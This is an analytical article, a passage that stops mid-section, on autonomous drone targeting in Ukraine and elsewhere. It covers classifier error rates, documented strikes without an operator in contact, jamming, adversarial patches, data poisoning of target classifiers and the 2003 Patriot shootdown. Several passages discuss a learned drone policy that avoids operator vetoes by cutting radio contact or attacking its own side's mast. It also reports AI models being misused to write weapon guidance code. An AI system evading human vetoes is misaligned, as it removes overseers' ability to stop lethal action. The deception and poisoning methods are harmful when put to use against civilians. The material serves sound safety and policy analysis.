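Checking several frames would not reliably solve this, because a van that resembles an army truck in one frame will usually resemble one in the next. Requiring the original classifier to flag an object twice would leave 18 trucks and an average of 0.4 other objects only if errors in different frames were independent. A second sensor is more useful if it measures something different. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026), the ministry says its software compares an object's shape, surface and engine heat to separate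 real equipment from decoys. Heat could help to exclude a shed, but not a farm lorry that has just been driven, which is as warm as an army truck.

A pilot or a reconnaissance team can change the base rate. If scouts have found a column of trucks and half the objects in the camera's view belong to it, the share of the original classifier's targets that are wrong falls back to about 2 per cent. This is a good reason to restrict a drone to a small area around a recent sighting.

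The percentages in this example are invented, but Rob Lee, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, described the same kind of error in Russian weapons in December 2026. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, he said that Russia uses AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv, and that their target recognition still makes many mistakes. The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA quotes him as saying that the system often produces false positives and should never be used without a human. It also reports that some of the drones already operate fully autonomously.

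### An operator in the wrong category

A drone built from these parts could kill its operator by misidentifying a target. It can attack the crew's pickup if the pickup is inside the search area and the detector labels it as an enemy truck. If engineers have frozen all the parts, the drone cannot attack its operator to avoid a veto, the way the drone in Hamilton's story does, because nothing in the chain predicts what the operator will do or adds up future rewards.

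The risk is greater for a drone that hunts other drone crews. Russia's Rubicon centre has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority, according to Euromaidan Press. An autonomous drone with that mission would need to detect the antennas, vans and dugouts that such crews use, and its own crew probably uses similar ones.

Investigators could distinguish this kind of accident from a learned attack on the operator. A drone that misclassifies a pickup will attack it whether or not anyone inside has issued a veto, and will also attack an empty pickup of the same model. A policy that had learned to escape vetoes would attack mainly when it predicted one, and attacking an empty vehicle would not help it avoid one. Keeping the search area away from friendly troops, arming the warhead only after the drone has flown past them, and adding friendly vehicles to the training images would all reduce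 deaths from misclassification, but none of these measures would remove a bad incentive from a learned policy.

Adding a learned planner would change the threat model. Euromaidan Press contrasts the usual chain of separate models with an "agentic" approach, in which developers give the system a task and let it find a method. A planner rewarded for every truck destroyed could have the same incentive as Hamilton's drone to escape a veto, perhaps by choosing routes without radio contact.

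Ordinary route planning could also cut a drone off from its operator by accident. According to Ukrainska Pravda, a Ukrainian program plans routes before launch, using terrain and radar blind spots to keep drones away from air defences. A ridge that hides a drone from enemy radar may also block its operator's radio signal. This could happen even if the program has no representation of the operator's veto. Engineers could prevent it by requiring routes that keep the drone in radio contact.

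The effects of learning in the field would depend on which part of the system was learning. A detector that updated itself from combat footage might start to flag new kinds of vehicles before anyone had tested it, but it still would not plan. A policy that learned from mission scores could be more dangerous, because after its last test it might learn to avoid being recalled. Ukrainian engineers often retrain their models on new battlefield data, according to CSIS. As long as they do this on the ground, they can test each version before a drone carries it.

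A drone that could choose among missions against trucks, antennas and command posts could attack more kinds of objects, including its own side's communications equipment. If the drone chose missions by a fixed rule, this would mainly create more opportunities for misclassification. A learned planner working under a veto could also have the same reason as Hamilton's drone to attack its own side's radio mast, which is to block the veto.

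## Two attacks in Ukraine with no operator in contact

In two reported attacks in Ukraine, drones killed people while no operator could watch through their cameras or call them back. The first took place near Bakhmut, probably in 2024, and killed soldiers. The second killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The evidence for the second is much better, although it doesn't show that the software chose the wrong target.

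### The Bakhmut test

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who founded the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, disclosed the first attack in June 2026 at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. By his account, ten quadcopters took off near Bakhmut and neighbouring Chasiv Yar in a mode called "Terminator". According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, they flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched an assigned stretch of the front and attacked whatever their software recognised. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told New Scientist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

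The unit then sent piloted drones to look at the area. Kokhanovskyy said they found a couple of dead soldiers and one destroyed truck. Nobody has published video of the attack or any other direct proof. Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living, so he has a reason to describe the technology as effective.

A later flight can show a body and a burnt truck, but it can't easily show what hit them, because artillery, mines and ordinary drones also kill people on the same front. To connect these losses with the ten quadcopters, the unit would need pictures of the same ground taken shortly before the attack, identifiable debris, or video stored on the drones.

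If the account is accurate and each target took one drone, seven drones are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, found nothing, or exploded somewhere the piloted drones did not look. Any attack on the wrong person would be among those seven, so the reported hits are no basis for estimating the error rate.

The test was apparently a one-off. Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, though officials and companies were discussing whether to relax the rule. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment took no part in the test, said his soldiers always keep an operator involved. But the rule seems to have had exceptions. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system on fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia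 Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

### An earlier claim from Libya

In 2021, some news outlets had already announced the first killing by an autonomous drone, relying on a United Nations panel's report about fighting near Tripoli in March 2020. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints part of that report. The panel wrote that government forces had "hunted down" retreating troops with unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and can fly under manual control or steer by machine vision. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

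The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon attacked whom, and a drone that can attack without a connection may still have had one. The panel mentioned "significant casualties". A Verge article in Rešlová's collection applies this phrase to the retreating troops, but the panel's sentence follows a reference to their Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to be about those. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute any death to one drone.

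The panel also had few ways to check. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that war and the pandemic kept the panel's members largely at a distance, so they relied mainly on testimony and social media. Without radio intercepts, it is hard to see how they could have known that a drone was flying without a link to an operator.

Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied its drones had attacked autonomously. The Turkish defence official İsmail Demir said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field such a capability but kept navigation to the target under human control. Both the denials and the marketing that made the claim plausible come from interested parties. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*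 warns that contractors' claims about artificial intelligence are often no more credible than such denials, and that even taking a weapon apart may not show what it can do.

The Bakhmut account is somewhat stronger than the Libyan one because a named person in the Ukrainian drone industry says that drones with no link to an operator attacked people. The panel's report on Libya does not establish that any such attack happened.

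### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six Russian Molniyas, which are small, mass-produced fixed-wing drones, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby. According to The Insider, it killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators gave The New York Times reasons to think that nobody was flying the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists these reasons, some of which are much more informative than others.

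| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from the group | No pilot was steering | A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras | The drone could recognise objects in flight | Camera navigation can use the same computer |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by comparing them with the ground below | How it chose a target |
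| Code listing categories of target | The software could pick out certain objects to attack | Which object it had picked, if any, when it crashed |

The first three findings would also fit a drone that flies to a point on a map and dives, with no target recognition. Only the code suggests that the drone could choose a target. Investigators could read it because the Russians had not encrypted the computer and some of the drones had failed to explode and stayed largely intact. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that nobody can verify what drones saw or targeted on jammed missions. Recovering intact drones partly addresses this problem, because a drone can record its decisions without a radio link, though the record may not survive if the warhead explodes.

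Ukrainian officials showed reporters two wrecked drones with Nvidia computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article. Part of the case about that drone is therefore inferred from similar drones used in the same series of attacks. The inference is reasonable for the hardware, since the model is mass-produced, but weaker for the software, because Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May and may have loaded different versions on different flights.

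Investigators believe operators sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was meant to find a propane tank by itself. Tom's Hardware reports that it instead failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

The collision is a reason to doubt that the drone had already locked onto a tank. If its camera could see a tank, the straight line between them was clear, and a drone flying along that line would have missed the building. The drone may have been navigating towards the station with no tank in view. It may also have had a tank in view but drifted off the line because of wind or a wide turn, or caught a wing on the building's corner. The published findings don't distinguish between these possibilities.

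Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. There is strong evidence that the drone had no operator in contact. There is also fairly strong evidence that its software could select a target, but none that the software selected the people who died.

### What would have saved the three people

Four things contributed to the deaths. People chose the petrol station and the category of object to attack. They let software choose the particular tank. The drone then failed to get past a building, and it had no radio link through which anyone could steer it away or recall it.

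Even a perfect classifier, able to tell a propane tank from a water tank every time, would not have kept the drone from hitting the wall. The drone needed better guidance, such as a map with building heights or a sensor that measured the distance to obstacles. A stored overhead picture shows the outline of an apartment block but does not directly give its height.

Better guidance might have saved these three people but killed others, because the target people had chosen was a tank of fuel gas at a petrol station in a city. If the drone had cleared the building, it would have attacked the tank, and drivers and staff could have been standing beside it.

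Engineers could also train the detector to recognise people, and program the drone to break off when it finds any near the target. But the people at the foot of the building may not have been in the camera's view. A fixed-wing drone also can't hover until they leave, so before launch someone must choose an empty place for it to crash if it breaks off.

A simpler measure would be to keep the warhead unarmed until the software has locked onto a target. If the Molniya had not yet locked onto a tank, the result would have been the crash of a small aircraft rather than an explosion. The measure would have made no difference if it had already locked on.

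With a working link, a pilot might have avoided the wall by reacting early enough to allow for the video delay. The pilot might also have noticed the people and turned away, but a link would not have guaranteed this, since the crew had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, and observes that the operators chose a category of target, not a particular victim. The operators also chose the place, which largely determined who would be nearby. People loaded terrain images and target categories onto the Molniyas before launch, and nobody has reported that the software learned in flight. The article's broader warning that machine learning weapons adapt in real time and find opportunities their designers did not foresee therefore does not fit what investigators found.

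Classification would have mattered more near Bakhmut, because the drones there were meant to attack anything their software recognised. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, in the article that Rešlová reprints, compares weapons that use image recognition with older ones that home in on radar signals. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto an air-defence radar when it transmits. An image classifier might label a child a soldier, but a radar-homing weapon is less likely to target a child by mistake because children don't carry powerful radars.

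Even a classifier that recognised every soldier would still identify wounded or surrendering soldiers as targets. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) suggests that a machine might detect surrender when someone drops a weapon. But an unconscious soldier may still be holding one, and a camera cannot see an internal injury. "Everything will be dead" is therefore a poor rule for an area where such soldiers might be present.

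### Why jamming pushes both armies this way

A piloted drone normally depends on two radio links, one carrying video to the pilot and one carrying commands back. Many drones also use satellite signals to find their position. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, and each army has responded by having drones do more on their own. Russia's V2U attack drone navigates by camera, which Ukrainian intelligence sees as a response to Ukraine's disruption of satellite navigation, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Russian jamming has led Ukrainian developers to make similar changes, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*.

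Terminal guidance is enough if the pilot can see the target before the link fails. If the link fails earlier, the crew has to rely on fixed coordinates or let the drone find a target. Coordinates work for a fuel tank if the drone's estimate of its own position is accurate to within a few metres. If the estimate is 50 metres off, the drone needs to recognise the tank to correct its aim. Coordinates are of little use against a truck that may have moved by the time the drone arrives, so the pressure on crews to let the drone choose the target is stronger for vehicles and people.

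This pressure exists even when the software is much worse than a pilot. Suppose that 1,000 drones are launched and jamming leaves only a fifth of them with a working link. If pilots hit something in 40 per cent of attacks when the link holds, and 2 per cent of those hits are on the wrong target, they score 80 hits, of which about 78 are right. If autonomous drones hit something in only 15 per cent of attacks, and 30 per cent of those hits are on the wrong target, the same 1,000 launches produce 150 hits, 105 of them right and 45 wrong.

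Under jamming, an army that counts only destroyed enemy equipment would choose the autonomous drones, because they would score 105 right hits, compared with 78 for the piloted drones. Switching would raise wrong hits from about two to 45. Without jamming, the pilots would score about 392 right hits, and the army would have no reason to switch. These figures are invented, but they show how a defender's jammer can increase the danger to people near the target while reducing the number of piloted drones that get through.

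Radio silence also makes a drone harder to detect and gives the enemy no signals to trace to the drone's crew. The drones that flew at Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing, so the city's defenders had one less form of warning and no control link to jam.

Armies can avoid jamming without autonomous targeting. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands without radio, although the cable limits their range and can snag. According to Glavcom, Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, argues that human control remains more effective at this stage of the war. That is probably true wherever a pilot still has a connection. The attack on Zaporizhzhia was different because the crew had given up the connection before the drone took off.

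### Cheap computers and AI-written software

The Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, starting at $249. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian investigators have found it in four families of Russian weapon: the V2U, an upgraded Shahed, the S-71M cruise missile and the Molniya. US export controls on the large AI chips used in data centres do not cover these small modules. Nvidia says it does not sell them in Russia and cannot track them once customers resell them. Ukrainian intelligence dated the module in one S-71M to March 2025, long after the West had imposed broad sanctions, and Ukrainian authorities say about 60 per cent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider.

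Tighter controls on this one product would probably have a limited effect. The version in the upgraded Shahed can perform 67 trillion operations per second. A small object detector needs roughly 10 billion operations per picture, or 0.3 trillion per second at 30 pictures a second. On paper, that is less than half a per cent of the computer's capacity, so a much weaker chip could run the detector.

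Software used to be a bigger obstacle, because few engineers could write it. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at the AI company Anthropic, said AI models had become better over the past year at optimising software for drones and missiles (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a simulated test in which each model wrote code to steer a small drone into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away, using a forward camera, motion sensors and a barometer. The model could revise its code after each of 12 launches. Code by Opus 5, the best performer, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 per cent of launches and a moving one on 47 per cent. When the vehicle had dull colours, the rate fell to 8 per cent, and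 no model coped reliably with camouflage, decoys or evasive driving. Code by Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit the parked car on 15 per cent of launches.

The correct vehicle was already marked in the first frame, so the test measured guidance and not target selection. The test also took place without real weather or hardware, and that gap matters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had failed.

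The same publication describes a project much closer to the attacks in Ukraine. In May 2026 a small team of Russian developers, probably freelancers, began using Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The drones were meant to share information, steer themselves onto targets by camera and locate enemy drone crews from their radio signals. Onboard software could select targets, including people, and order detonation without a human decision. The team ran the system in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic banned the accounts and does not report that any drones flew. It could not verify the developers' claims that Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry, had funded them.

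The developers trained their classifier on combat footage from Ukraine. They labeled the objects in it "enemy" or "friendly" and put Russian equipment on a list of things not to attack. Anthropic mentions no category for civilians. If there was none, a family car could escape attack only if the software ignored it or mistook it for Russian equipment.

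## Deceiving a target classifier

An enemy can make a weapon attack the wrong target even if the weapon's objective and training method are sound. The enemy can change the scene in front of the sensor, corrupt the model's training images, or take over the software. Changing the scene requires the least access, and people already do this around real weapons.

### The bus and the ostrich

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which researchers got an image classifier to label school buses as ostriches by slightly modifying the pictures.

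Training adjusts a model's weights to fit a fixed set of pictures. An attacker with a copy of the model can instead hold the weights fixed and adjust a picture until the right label becomes unlikely. Each pixel needs to change only slightly, because the effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a simple model computes a weighted sum of 100,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1, and uses the standard logistic formula to turn it into the probability that a picture shows a bus. If the weights average 0.005 in absolute value, moving every brightness value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the sum reduces it by 100,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5, which is enough to cut the probability from 92 per cent to 8.

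Amoroso and colleagues apply this to the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that armies may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. They argue that errors like mistaking a school bus for an ostrich could be catastrophic, because the law protects a school bus in normal use. But a drone that targets trucks will not attack a bus it has classified as an ostrich. The dangerous error is classifying a protected object as a target, and their second example, a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle, is closer to that.

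The bus experiments also altered the image itself, which an enemy can't do to a drone's video without breaking into the drone's systems. Otherwise, the enemy has to alter the scene in a way that works on a moving camera in bad light. Amoroso and colleagues cite one case of altering the scene, in which researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign and a system read it as a 30-mph speed limit sign.

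Their best argument is that a weapon might meet the ICRC's proposed standard on a test range and stop meeting it once an enemy starts to manipulate what its sensors pick up. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

### Cardboard boxes, striped trucks and plastic sheeting

People can fool a detector without any access to the model if they can guess what its training pictures left out. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells an exercise from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. To develop a system that detects people approaching a squad, DARPA engineers trained it on Marines who walked around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system unnoticed, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300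 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The Marines had created a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The story comes from a DARPA official's recollection, which does not include how often the system detected people who simply walked. Scharre said the story did not indicate what AI could do by 2023.

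Russian crews seem to be trying the same thing on Ukraine's roads. In June 2026 the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that military trucks had appeared with zebra stripes as Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on supply routes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, said that a person would easily recognize a striped truck, but developers would have to retrain a classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, and a truck with black-and-white swirls has already appeared. RFE/RL does not say how many trucks the paint has saved.

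The same method can protect civilians. Tom's Hardware reported that after the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia, the city's defenders propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. They had unusually good information from the captured drone computers about which kinds of object the software was looking for. If investigators also recovered the trained model, they could test arrangements of sheeting against it before putting any up. No results for the sheeting have been published. Its effect would also depend on what a drone does when it finds no tank, since a drone that goes on to the next best match might hit something else near the petrol station.

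### What physical tests have found

Recent experiments on real or model vehicles have mostly tried to hide them from detectors, and the results have varied widely. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed patterns placed on and around three real cars, filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. The patterns cut the detector's confidence that a car was there to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level.

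Those figures show the detector's confidence as a share of its normal level, not how often cars escape detection. If a drone attacks only objects that score above 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 escapes when its score falls to 20 per cent of normal (0.18), but not when it falls to 75 per cent (0.68). Woo and Lee had full access to the detector, an old design called YOLOv3. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced confidence by 29 per cent, so part of the effect probably comes from covering the roof, whatever the pattern.

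In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested printed decals on toy vehicles, photographed from distances that matched their simulated altitudes, and had no successes in 21 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, which is above the 12.1 per cent predicted in simulation. If the simulated rate were correct, 21 failures in a row would happen about 7 per cent of the time.

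Their simulation suggests that distance matters because each pixel covers more ground from farther away, which blurs fine detail. Seen from nearly overhead, the decal defeated one model in 69 per cent of cases at 19 to 30 metres and 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. A decal like this might therefore start to work only when a drone is already diving, after a pilot or the software has chosen the target.

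Other tests report much higher success rates. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car succeeded 66 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the group of machine learning models it was tested against. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), projected patterns hid the vehicle in every physical test picture, but there were too few pictures to calculate the usual accuracy measure reliably. None of these experiments involved a weapon in flight.

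DARPA similarly describes the risks to battlefield AI systems as "largely unknown" on its page for SABER, a programme that attacks the Pentagon's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. An earlier programme, GARD, concentrated on defences and produced a virtual testbed and a software toolbox. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down.

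SABER is meant to test whole machines. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, it runs for about two years, with nine months of exercises against driverless ground vehicles followed by nine months against drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the attacking team will get different amounts of information about each system and will need to consider effects on more than one sensor. Varying the information should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge, which an enemy may not have. The work was still under way in February 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract.

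### Poisoned data and altered software

An enemy with access to the training pictures can plant an error in them, which is called data poisoning. For example, the enemy could add pictures of civilian vehicles that carry a particular mark and label them "tank". The model may learn that the mark means "tank". It would still pass its tests, because none of the test pictures contains the mark.

Poisoning a classifier normally requires access to the developers' pictures or labels before training. An army that retrains on battlefield footage gives its enemy a weaker form of access, because the enemy can choose what to place in view of the camera. The developers still write the labels, so the enemy would have to deceive them too. DARPA lists poisoning among the risks that research has confirmed in theory but nobody has practically demonstrated in operational settings.

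Taking over a drone's software differs from deceiving its classifier, because the classifier can keep working correctly. Someone who can edit the drone's files could add buses to its target profile, delete the list of friendly vehicles, or move its search area 5 kilometres. If buses were added to the profile, the drone would correctly identify a bus and attack it.

To make such a change, an enemy has to get into the developer's network, a supplier's product or the computer that loads the drones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that attackers may break in during development, long before any fighting, to find a flaw or create one. This forecast is weak evidence about weapons, because it concerns software that defends computer networks and CSET itself calls it speculative. But spies and criminals already seek this kind of access to ordinary computer systems.

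Armies that send out new versions every few days give an intruder more opportunities. A drone can reject altered files by checking each update for a digital signature, a code that only the developer can produce, but this would not help if the intruder got in before the developer signed the update. Encryption would have kept Ukrainian investigators from reading the Molniyas' target categories, but it would not by itself have shown a Russian crew that someone had changed them.

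### Why hiding pays more often

An army can hide its own trucks from a classifier more easily than it can make a school bus look like a tank. It can paint its trucks at any time, but to alter how the bus looks, it has to get to the bus, or put something beside it, on ground that the other side may hold. Hiding is also technically easier, because a truck escapes if its score falls below the threshold, whatever class the model assigns it. The bus becomes a target only if the model assigns it a category on the target profile, with a high enough score, for long enough to attract an attack.

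One maritime experiment partly supports this. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) digitally placed printable patterns on pictures of hostile drone boats. The patterns hid the boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made the model label a hostile boat as harmless. Reifschneider did not test whether a pattern could make a harmless boat look hostile.

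Hiding a truck and diverting a drone onto a bus also bring an enemy different gains. The hidden truck survives to deliver its load. Diverting the drone wastes it, but a wooden dummy in an empty field would do that more easily. RFE/RL notes that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto bare concrete.

An enemy has a reason to make a drone target the wrong people when their deaths would help the enemy. A massacre could drive away the drone owner's allies or lead the owner to withdraw the weapon. Friendly fire is a more direct military gain. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) imagine an enemy that uses grenade flashes to make a tank brigade's vision system report cannon fire. The crews shoot at comrades two miles away and kill six. Waltzman and Szayna say they based the story on a real event, but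 the tanks in that event had no computer vision. In their scenario, the enemy needs only to produce a convincing signal in the right place, without touching the vehicles it wants destroyed.

Deception meant only to hide military targets can also get civilians killed. In the earlier example of 20 military trucks among 980 other objects, the classifier flagged 19 trucks and about 20 other objects. If stripes cut the share of trucks it finds from 95 to 30 per cent, it flags six trucks and the same 20 other objects. A drone that attacks one flagged object at random would pick the wrong target about 77 per cent of the time, up from about half. If the attacking army lowered the threshold to find the missed trucks, the classifier would also flag more civilian vehicles.

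Disguising a weapon as a civilian object carries the same danger. Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked ships with converted fishing boats, some carrying dummies that could pass for a crew, according to Reifschneider. A navy that responds by adding fishing boats to its target profile puts every real fishing crew on that coast at risk.

### Sensors, retraining and people

A second sensor helps most if the enemy can't fool both in the same way. Reifschneider's defence compares the type of boat identified by a camera with the boat's movement on radar. A boat classified as a pleasure boat looks suspicious if it heads straight for the harbour at 15 to 20 knots, and the check caught 94 to 95 per cent of such simulated attacks. Combined with a speed limit, it raised false alarms on 4.9 per cent of harmless approaches overall and 12.3 per cent of those by pleasure boats, which would mean about 25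 false alarms on a summer day with 200 pleasure boats. An attacker can avoid triggering either check by approaching slowly, which takes at least half an hour from 6 nautical miles.

How a weapon combines its sensors determines which kind of deception it resists. Suppose an enemy can fool a drone's camera 30 per cent of the time and its heat sensor 20 per cent of the time, independently, whether the enemy is hiding a target or faking one.

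| When the drone may attack | Enemy succeeds in hiding a target | Enemy succeeds in faking a target |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both sensors report a target | 44% | 6% |
| If either sensor reports a target | 6% | 44% |

Requiring agreement protects civilians but lets more real targets escape. An army losing soldiers to those targets will be tempted to drop the requirement.

Retraining can help a model recognise vehicles in a particular paint scheme, but the enemy can repaint them. CSET notes that researchers have found no defence that works against every form of deception, and that a model adapted to resist one form can be vulnerable to another. Retraining can also put people nearby at risk. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. Training a model to accept trucks in any colour or pattern makes it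 more likely to mistake civilian trucks for military ones, unless the developers also add many pictures of civilian trucks.

Amoroso and colleagues want a human decision-maker as a "fail-safe", because no operator would mistake a bus for an ostrich. Their argument is convincing when the deception exploits a quirk of the model. A person who must consent to each strike can reject a bus labelled "tank", but can't approve an attack on a truck that the software never flagged. The human check therefore works best when the software is tricked into labelling a civilian object as a target, which is the deception most dangerous to civilians.

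Human review works less well against decoys, which armies designed to fool people long before there were classifiers. CSIS reports that recognition software can counter some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Researchers are also working on patterns meant to fool both software and people, such as the clothing in *VFACamou* (2026), which is designed to hide the wearer from drone surveillance. An operator also can't rely on the software's explanations of its labels. Amoroso and colleagues describe a manipulated picture of a truck that a classifier labelled correctly, but the explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind the truck.

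An enemy can also combine deception with jamming. If the drone is allowed to strike without a reply from its operator, the enemy can present a false target and jam the link. Nobody could then see that the drone had mistaken a bus for a tank, for example.

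## When people approve what a machine has classified: Patriot in 2003 and target lists in Gaza

Requiring a person to approve each strike protects people only if the approver can recognise a wrong target. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two aircraft from their own coalition after a computer had classified them as missiles. In Gaza, an Israeli officer reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve a strike on each person whom a program had listed as a militant. In February 2026, the American military used targeting software to plan a strike on a site in Iran that had been a school for years.

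### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. The Army built it to shoot down aircraft but has used it mainly against ballistic missiles since the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study of how well the system suits its operators. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had no general air-defence role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

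Patriot's computer classified each object on its radar by comparing the object's flight with criteria that people had programmed in advance. It considered features including speed, altitude and angle of descent, according to the Australian Army's website The Cove. MIT Technology Review reports that the crew saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen.

The computer also used identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio question and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A missing reply counted as evidence that the object was hostile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like an enemy missile, sends no reply.

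Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent to a base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Tornado's flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, which may include the interceptor's flight.

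The British inquiry found that several safeguards had failed:

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have |
| The Tornado's transponder | It had a fault, probably a power failure, and the crew got no warning |
| The battery's IFF codes | Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used |
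| Information from other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |

Loading the Mode 1 codes might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure may have disabled its whole transponder. Narrower classification criteria would have been a better safeguard. Waiting would probably have worked too, because the inquiry concluded that the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But a Patriot crew that waits could be killed if the missile is real.

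U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Those rules allowed the crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

### The second shootdown

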